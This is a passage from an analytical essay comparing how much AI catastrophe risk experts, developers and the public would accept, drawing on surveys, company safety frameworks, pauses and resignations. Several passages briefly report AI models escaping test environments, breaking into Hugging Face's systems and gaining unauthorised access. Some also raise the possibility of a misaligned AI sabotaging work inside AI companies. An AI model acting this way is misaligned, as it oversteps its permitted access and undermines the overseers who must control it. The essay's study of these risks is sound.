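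Critics objected to the survey's questions and sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions specified no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone and were vague about what the AI could do and when.

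Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* explains that the invitation mentioned "progress in the field" and a payment, but not extinction. Three-quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the extinction question. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers signed up because they were worried, but it doesn't address Dietterich's point about framing, which would affect everyone who saw the question.

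Some evidence suggests that the wording of the question affects the estimates. Fortune also reports that the typical answer in 2022 rose from 5% to 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Chance may explain part of the difference, since different people answered the two versions, but the estimate is still imprecise if narrowing the question can double it.

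Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes Grace as saying that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage. Whether that belief is enough to decide if the risk is acceptable depends on a person's limit. If the true median were 0.5%, a tenth of the reported one, the risk would still be thousands of times too high for someone whose limit is one in a million, but it would become acceptable to someone whose limit is 1%.

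A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. In the Harvard audience, how much people had already heard about the arguments made no significant difference to their estimates before the event, presumably because nearly everyone who came was already concerned. This gives a little support to the second explanation.

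None of these surveys shows how much risk the researchers would accept. A researcher who answers 5% may consider that risk unacceptable or well worth taking.

### A survey that asked for the limit

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is a rare exception. It surveyed 111 US national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most had served in government, typically for about ten years, and the group included retired generals and former under secretaries. Nearly all had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, helped develop the questions.

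In the foreword, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan compare the exercise to a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to proceed.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance. The most common answer was between 1% and 5%. Most thought the chance of extinction within 50 years was below 1%.

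They also answered the question that other surveys leave out, which was what chance of catastrophe society should accept for the sake of AI leadership, with its economic and strategic benefits. The answers were far apart:

| Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% (by subtraction) | about 15% |
| 5% or more | 26% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

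The 26% include 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. Some respondents would therefore accept at least twenty times as much risk as others with similar careers. Excluding the undecided, about 46% chose a limit below 1% and about a third chose 5% or more, so the median is between 1% and 5%.

LEAP's median expert puts the chance of a much deadlier catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. A 5% risk would exceed the limit of about two-thirds of the IST respondents who named one. Only those with limits below 1% would clearly reject a 1% risk.

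### Comparing each person's estimate with their own limit

Because the same people answered both questions, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could check whether each person thought the risk exceeded their own limit. The group's typical estimate and typical limit would not show this. If half the group had a high estimate and a high limit, and the other half had a low estimate and a low limit, it would be possible that everyone thought the risk exceeded their own limit, or that no one did.

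Only 56 of the 111 experts gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than the limit they would accept, 9 (16%) put it in the same range and 22 (39%) put it in a lower one.

Nine people chose the same range for both questions, so their answers don't show whether their estimate is above their limit. Someone with an estimate of 4% and a limit of 1.5% would choose 1–5% both times, although their estimate is nearly three times their limit. Someone with the figures reversed would give the same answers but find the risk acceptable. The share who think the risk is above their limit is therefore between 45% and 61%.

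The report also describes the limit in two ways. The text calls it the maximum society should accept, but a chart caption refers to the range in which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. If respondents understood the question the second way, all nine people in the middle were over their limit, and 61% is the better figure.

The lowest range, "below 1%", covers both someone who would accept a 0.9% risk and someone who would accept one in a million. The third of these professionals who chose it might want AI to be as safe as an airliner, as most Australians did in the survey by Noetel's team, or they might think 1% is slightly too much.

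IST overstates these results. Its press release opens by saying that a majority of national security experts see the risk as at or above their tolerance, but the 34 people who did are 31% of the sample. The true share could be anywhere from 31%, if everyone who did not answer both questions was below their limit, to 80%, if they were all at or above it. One passage of the report states that most respondents believe risk "right now" exceeds their threshold, but the figure for strictly above is 45%, and the question was about the period to 2050. The press release also misreports a median probability of 33% that AI will escape human control within ten years as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen.

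The survey is worth checking for exaggerated alarm because the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported it and was a partner in the project. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The group's support is more a reason to distrust the headlines than the answers, because the limit question doesn't look designed to produce low answers. It reminded people of the benefits before asking what risk they would accept.

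The way IST recruited its respondents is a more serious problem. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing the survey. This produced a convenience sample, made up of the people who were easiest to reach, and IST acknowledges that it probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. Such people may well estimate higher risks than their colleagues do. It is less clear how their limits would differ, because enthusiasts for military AI and people who fear it would both consider the subject important.

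Even if the 56 people had been a random sample, the 61% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true share could be just under half. Sixteen of the 111 also gave their answers in an interview, where naming a 20% limit aloud might be uncomfortable.

Timing probably affected the estimates too. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that the survey began just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and ended just before an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. A repeat today might find higher estimates. The limits on acceptable risk should have changed less, because learning how likely a harm is doesn't give people a reason to change how much of it they accept. If both changed, that would suggest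 people base their limits partly on their estimates.

### Agreement on rules without agreement on numbers

These professionals could not agree on a number, but large majorities supported some prohibitions. Of those surveyed, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. Even the least popular prohibition, on AI in mass surveillance, had 52% support.

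Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept. A ban is easier to agree on, since someone who would accept a 0.01% risk and someone who would accept a 10% risk can both support it. But a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons doesn't settle whether a company should train a more capable model. That decision still requires someone to weigh the risk against the benefit.

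The group split again when asked about that trade-off in words. Thirty-eight percent wanted a balance between the speed of AI development and safety, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% leaned towards speed or strongly prioritised it. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher than society should accept ought to favour safety, at least if slowing down would reduce the risk. Some may have thought slowing down would not help because China would continue developing AI.

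AI researchers also broadly supported caution when a survey described it in words. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile was a higher priority for 77% than directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most tasks. The other 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

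That result depends heavily on the word "acceptable", since people with very different limits can all want an acceptable risk-benefit profile. Many respondents also gave up little by ranking it above the direct pursuit of AGI, because 76% thought at the time that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Still, the result shows that in early 2025 most of these researchers did not consider AGI a goal to pursue regardless of risk.

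### The missing comparison

No published survey appears to have asked developers and the public the same question about acceptable risk. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) come fairly close in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked AI experts and registered US voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks, and about the policies they preferred. But none of these answers by itself shows how much risk a respondent would accept.

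*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance. It argued that developers were setting one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders could not tell what it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence in one company's framework that the company had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

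The IST survey is an imperfect substitute, but its results are similar to those of the Australian survey. About 46% of the professionals who named a limit put it below 1%, and half of the Australians refused a 1% risk of catastrophe. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that experts and the public have about the same tolerance.

But the Australians were considering an end to climate change and 20 more years of life, while the professionals were considering American leadership in AI, which many people would value far less. If the professionals had been offered the same benefits as the Australians, more of them might have accepted a 1% risk, and a gap between the two groups would have appeared. The professionals were also judging what society should accept, which may differ from what they would accept for themselves, and they are not developers. A general who wants the United States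 to stay ahead of China and an engineer whose shares in an AI company are worth millions have different reasons to tolerate risk.

Claims that developers accept many times more risk than the public usually compare one group's estimate of the risk with the most risk another group would accept. Without asking both groups the same question, researchers can't show from surveys that developers tolerate more risk than the public, let alone how much more. They also can't tell whether better evidence about the odds would bring the two sides together, because they don't know how much of the disagreement comes from different estimates.

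IST's question would be a reasonable starting point for a survey of both groups. The survey would need to split the question's lowest range, perhaps at one in a thousand and one in a million, and replace "AI leadership" with benefits that a nurse and an AI engineer could both picture. The engineers would also need to answer anonymously, because few people would want their employer to know they consider its latest model too dangerous to build.

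## What developers accept, in words and in conduct

Researchers have seldom surveyed developers on how much risk they would accept, so the evidence has to come from public statements by leaders and staff, the safety policies their companies publish, and decisions to train, release, pause or resign. In their statements, developers mostly estimate the risk without saying how much they would accept. The policies describe harms but don't give probabilities. Decisions show what risk a company tolerates in practice, but only for the change in risk it thinks its own choice makes.

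### What leaders and staff say

The most specific recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Most of the national security professionals in the IST survey put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, so Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times as high over a period one-fifth as long. It is close to Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for "doom", though Amodei's figure has no clear date or definition.

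Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and wrote that executives soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If Coxon and Marks are both right, public statements understate what developers believe. But both were describing colleagues they know and gave no count, and all three men worked at a company that has long presented itself as the most concerned with safety. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, complained in July that the discourse of rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Some developers may go ahead because they think the danger is small.

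Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he, at least, had little to gain. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, but saying publicly that your employer has no plan for its central technical problem is unlikely to impress investors. The share prospectuses may turn out to be better evidence than any of these posts, because a company can be sued over misleading statements about its risks.

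Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The two judgments are compatible if most of the danger comes from systems not yet built. They also show why a company's willingness to release one model is weak evidence of the total risk it would accept. If a developer released 20 models over a decade, each with an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe, it could call every release low-risk, but the total risk would be 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%.

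None of these people stated the most risk they would accept. Hubinger, who put the risk at 10%, may think it is worth taking for the benefits, or may consider it intolerable and be working to reduce it.

### What the safety frameworks leave out

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and controlling the most severe risks from its models. Anthropic's current framework states no maximum acceptable probability of harm. Neither did the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. None of the 12 companies assessed in the paper had stated a tolerance that combined a probability with a severity.

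SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% if it does not mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Nearly every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its tolerance.

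The companies are better at describing the harms they want to prevent. Meta lists a catastrophic outcome for each type of risk, including widespread economic damage from automated fraud. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets a much lower threshold for deliberate misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no tolerance for losing control of an AI. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it, and explicitly declines to set criteria for accepting risk from misaligned models.

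These definitions don't include a probability, so they can't be compared with the public's answers. A reader of OpenAI's definition can't tell whether the company would release a model with a 1% chance of killing thousands of people, or would hold one back over a one-in-a-million chance. The companies instead specify capabilities that call for stronger safeguards and let a few executives judge the odds. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

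A low score does not prove that a company is reckless, because SaferAI judged the documents at face value. A company with strict private rules and a vague public policy would score badly. A company can also do less than its policy promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without safety documentation, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, though this does not obviously affect the larger developers' scores.

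### Newer versions

SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's framework that the company has since replaced. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

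Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not make certain catastrophes significantly more likely. It also promises regular risk reports explaining whether the benefits of its own models justify the risks. That comparison determines a risk tolerance, but Anthropic puts no figure on the benefits or the risks. An executive who would accept at most a 0.01% risk of catastrophe and one who would accept up to 10% could therefore follow the same policy and reach opposite decisions.

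Google DeepMind's revisions made its framework less specific. An earlier version described one dangerous capability as speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace. The later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also added a clause that lets it consider competitors when judging the risk of a release.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting that document, most of which dated from 2023. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and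 a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These procedures could make its decisions more careful, but an outsider would need to know what level of remaining risk OpenAI counts as safe to learn its tolerance from a safety case.

### Pauses and releases in 2026

The companies' decisions in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what they will not accept. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune (2026).

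OpenAI went further on 18 August, when it announced a two-week pause in parts of its AI development, its first for safety reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated Astra, then an unreleased model, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating required a pause while the company worked out further safeguards.

The pause was short. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. By 9 September it had released Astra. The new safeguards may have reduced the risk to a level OpenAI had always considered acceptable, or the company may have decided to accept more risk than its framework originally allowed. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI gave no probability for the risk before or after the pause and was rewriting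 the framework at the time.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, it did so after a research model gained limited internet access. The company evidently has some limit on the risk it will accept, and will give up nearly two weeks of work when it thinks it has reached that limit. But a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model. A company might pause for two weeks to remove a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe and still accept a 1% risk if the only alternative were to stop for ten years.

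Anthropic did not match the August pause, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Yet that month it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also decided not to release its most powerful model but was not slowing development overall.

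Anthropic may have kept Model 2 private for reasons other than caution. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the model could be too specialised for general release, or that the company feared speeding up its rivals. Keeping the model private prevents misuse by customers, but Anthropic still uses it internally, so sabotage by a misaligned AI remains possible. According to Anthropic's own policy, such sabotage is most likely in the near term to occur inside the major AI companies.

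### Does carrying on mean accepting 10%?

Hubinger estimates a risk above 10%, and Anthropic keeps building more capable models. This doesn't show that Anthropic accepts a 10% chance of human extinction.

Hubinger gave the estimate but does not make the decision. If the executives who do make it think the risk is 2%, carrying on shows only that they might accept a 2% risk. Hubinger's estimate also covers everything that every AI developer in the world might do over ten years, whereas a release decision covers one company's model.

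The company may also expect to stop later. If its leaders would accept no more than a 1% risk but think almost all the danger lies in the last three years of the decade, they could reasonably continue today and plan to stop before those years begin. But Thezvi expects AI companies to change their thresholds, or find a way around them, whenever a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. If so, a company that expects to stop in time may be wrong about what it will do.

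Finally, the company may believe that stopping would not remove the risk. Marks says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Building because of commercial pressure reveals a higher tolerance, since the company is taking more risk to gain a benefit, but building out of fear of competitors may not.

### The marginal-risk defence

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12% if a careful company stays out of the race and 11% if it joins. The company's marginal risk is then minus one percentage point, meaning that its joining makes the world slightly safer. If its leaders think no risk above 0.1% is acceptable, they would reject both 12% and 11%, and would stop every developer if they could. But since they can only choose between the two, joining is the better option.

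Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its current policy. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

The marginal-risk defence also has a weaker form, in which the company accepts that it adds some risk but argues that the amount is small. The earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had already developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small". If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk, each can call its own share small even though the total increase is ten points.

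Even the stronger form depends on an uncertain calculation. A careful company reduces risk through its safety research and example, but it may also increase risk by giving its rivals another competitor to beat. The 11% figure is the result of both effects, and it changes easily:

| Assumption | Reduction from safety work | Increase from a faster race | Total risk if the company joins |
|---|---|---|---|
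| The company's own estimate | 3 points | 2 points | 11% |
| The race effect is twice as large | 3 points | 4 points | 13% |
| The safety work is half as effective | 1.5 points | 2 points | 12.5% |

All of these figures are invented, but the LEAP survey suggests that the race effect could be large. The median expert in the survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 four percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. On those estimates, a company that made the rapid scenario 25 percentage points more likely would add one percentage point of risk. The company would make the world safer only if its safety work removed more risk than that. Nobody knows how much any one company has changed the pace, and people who have devoted their careers to a company are not the best judges of whether it should exist.

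Another objection is that every company can make the same claim. Suppose four companies are racing and the total risk is 11%. Each correctly believes that the risk would rise to 12% if it alone dropped out. No company therefore has a reason to leave, even though the risk would fall to 1% if all four stopped. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But the companies could avoid those risks by stopping together, even if no company can avoid its rivals' risks alone.

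Standards can also fall over time when companies judge themselves against one another. SaferAI warns that if one company weakens its safeguards, it lowers the baseline for the rest. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their rivals ignore the thresholds. Both concerns are reasonable and make a good case for rules that apply to everyone.

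The marginal argument is also hard to check, because outsiders can't observe what would have happened if the company had not taken part. Anthropic has adopted some controls on its own use of the argument. If it decides that the industry's overall risk is high and continues partly because of the marginal argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to secure regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

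Neither body is fully independent of the company, and Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. Outsiders who have looked closely have found problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to unpublished material. That part concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The risk from Anthropic's own models should be easier to assess than what OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

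A company that truly rejects both 12% and 11% should behave differently once it has a better option. Anthropic has committed to doing so in some circumstances. If it has a model able to automate AI research and is clearly ahead of all its competitors, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety if they all have strong protections. Keeping the first promise would be good evidence that its tolerance is lower than its conduct now suggests. But Anthropic would judge whether it was clearly ahead, and the promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

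### The staff letter

A company that dislikes both options should also want a rule that binds everyone, and many developers say they do. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. They warned that AI capabilities could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed. According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatories within days, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

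OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it. It has since called for mandatory national safety requirements in its policy proposals. Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing the letter on the same day that Zuckerberg criticised the talk of doom.

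The letter is good evidence that many developers worry about the pace of AI, but weak evidence of how much risk they would accept. Its signatories ask for the ability to slow down later, which someone who would accept a risk of up to 20% could want as much as someone who would accept no more than 0.01%. Signatories also give up little by signing, especially when their employer agrees with the letter. The number of signatures doesn't show what proportion of developers agree, because the people who did not sign may have objected to the letter, feared for their jobs or never read it.

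### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon left the industry in September, giving up his unvested equity, after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

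Coxon, who had worked under the marginal-risk defence, was attacking it directly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". An individual employee can make the marginal-risk argument even more easily than a company can, since a large AI company can usually replace one researcher.

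Coxon's resignation suggests that he saw more risk than he was willing to accept, or that he no longer believed his work reduced it. The colleagues who stayed aren't necessarily willing to accept more risk than he was. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but said that Anthropic was trying its best, so the two may disagree mainly about whether working there helps. Departures like this one can also change the balance of opinion among those who remain.

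Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, including Coxon's resignation and the July letter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, then quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026).

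Executives at both companies have also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict. They say that more powerful models are usually better at doing what users intend, although the consequences can be worse when they fail to. Pachocki has argued that developers need more powerful AI to make future systems safe. If he is right, stopping could increase long-term risk, so even a developer with a very low tolerance for risk might have a reason to continue. But he has also called a race towards self-improving AI risky, and has favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company.

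## How the groups judge everyday risks

Fraud, lost work, privacy breaches and wrong advice from AI already happen, so people can judge them without imagining an unprecedented event. In several surveys, experts and the public answered the same or similar questions about these harms. The two groups mostly worry about the same things but disagree much more about how AI will benefit them.

### Similar worries, different hopes

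*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) compared a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers with 2023 surveys of the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The other 4% of researchers and 15% of the public gave neither answer. Excluding them raises the 87% to 91% and the 57% to 67%, so public uncertainty explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

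The groups are furthest apart on benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did not expect it to have one. When asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Their rankings differed only from fourth place down, where the public put worse customer service and the researchers put less contact between people.

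Two groups can pick the same risks from a list and still disagree about how large those risks are. Someone who thinks AI fraud will hit one household in ten ticks the same box as someone who thinks it will hit one in ten thousand. The two groups also answered about a year apart, and the researchers worked in 92 countries, with only 11% of them in Britain. The British researchers gave much the same answers as the rest, so nationality probably matters little. Timing could matter more, because opinion on AI changes. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. But swings of eight or nine points are too small to account for a gap of 35 points.

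Two Pew Research Center surveys avoid both problems. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States the same questions between August and October 2024. They found the experts through the programmes of 21 AI conferences.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
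| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |

The groups are about 50 points apart on both questions about benefits, but almost level on inaccurate information and bias. In *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, the two groups also agreed on privacy, ranking it first among the areas where they expected AI to do more harm than good by 2040. The experts were not a scientific sample, so their ranking is only weak evidence of agreement.

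Averages can hide people who see large risks and large benefits at the same time. Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, sorted 2,700 Americans by how much of each they expected, and Luye Bao later led a similar study of 2,352 AI scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues quote the resulting shares:

| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (high benefits, low risks) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
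| Ambivalent (high benefits, high risks) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical (low benefits, high risks) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists are no less likely than the public to see high risks (50% against 47%), but they are more than twice as likely to see high benefits (62% against 26%). The risk figures combine the ambivalent and the sceptical, and the benefit figures combine the positive and the ambivalent.

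In the formula *B* / (*B* + *H*), the experts appear to have a larger *B* than the public and a similar *H*, so they could accept a higher risk of ordinary harm without caring any less about the people harmed. The two groups value the benefits so differently largely because of who expects to receive them.

### How close these experts are to developers

Few people in these samples are developers. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Only 7.6% of those invited took part.

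Some results do compare experts by employer, however. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The public's figure was 59%, so academics were much closer to the public than to industry experts on this question. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Yet 9% of company researchers named jobs as their greatest worry, compared with 7% of university researchers, so working in industry doesn't seem to make people complacent about every harm.

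Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public. About half of the practitioners (51%) and 77% of the public expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative. The practitioners were more pessimistic than Pew's experts, 56% of whom expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Loakman and Lin suggest that some practitioners may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction.

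### Jobs and training data

The public and experts mostly agree about harms, but jobs are the main exception. In Pew's surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. By 2026 the public had become more pessimistic, and 79% of Americans told Gallup they expected fewer jobs within ten years.

Experts are sometimes as pessimistic as the public about particular jobs, or more so. Pew found that 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, while about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer for cashiers. Experts were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall. This may be because they expect new jobs to replace old ones, rather than because they think existing jobs are safe, and new jobs would not necessarily help an older cashier who is laid off.

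The groups also disagree about training data. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available material, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. The question did not mention that much of this material is under copyright. Majorities of both groups were against the practice (64% of practitioners and 90% of the public), but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public.

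The large gap rests on a small sample, since 31% of 76 practitioners is only about 24 people. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, so neither group is a representative sample. In O'Donovan and colleagues' larger survey, one in four researchers would let companies train on any public text or images, which is close to Loakman and Lin's figure. But 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers would require the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public in a 2023 poll. A quarter of the public and 5% of the researchers answered "don't know". Without those people, the shares are similar, at about 49% for both the public and academics and 45% for industry researchers.

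The different answer options probably explain much of the conflict between the two surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents could choose a system in which creators opt out, while Loakman and Lin's could only state how far they agreed with training without consent. Someone who would be satisfied with an opt-out might disagree with training without consent but not demand explicit permission. It is therefore safe to say that more practitioners than members of the public would accept training without consent, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

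### What the weights on risk and benefit measure

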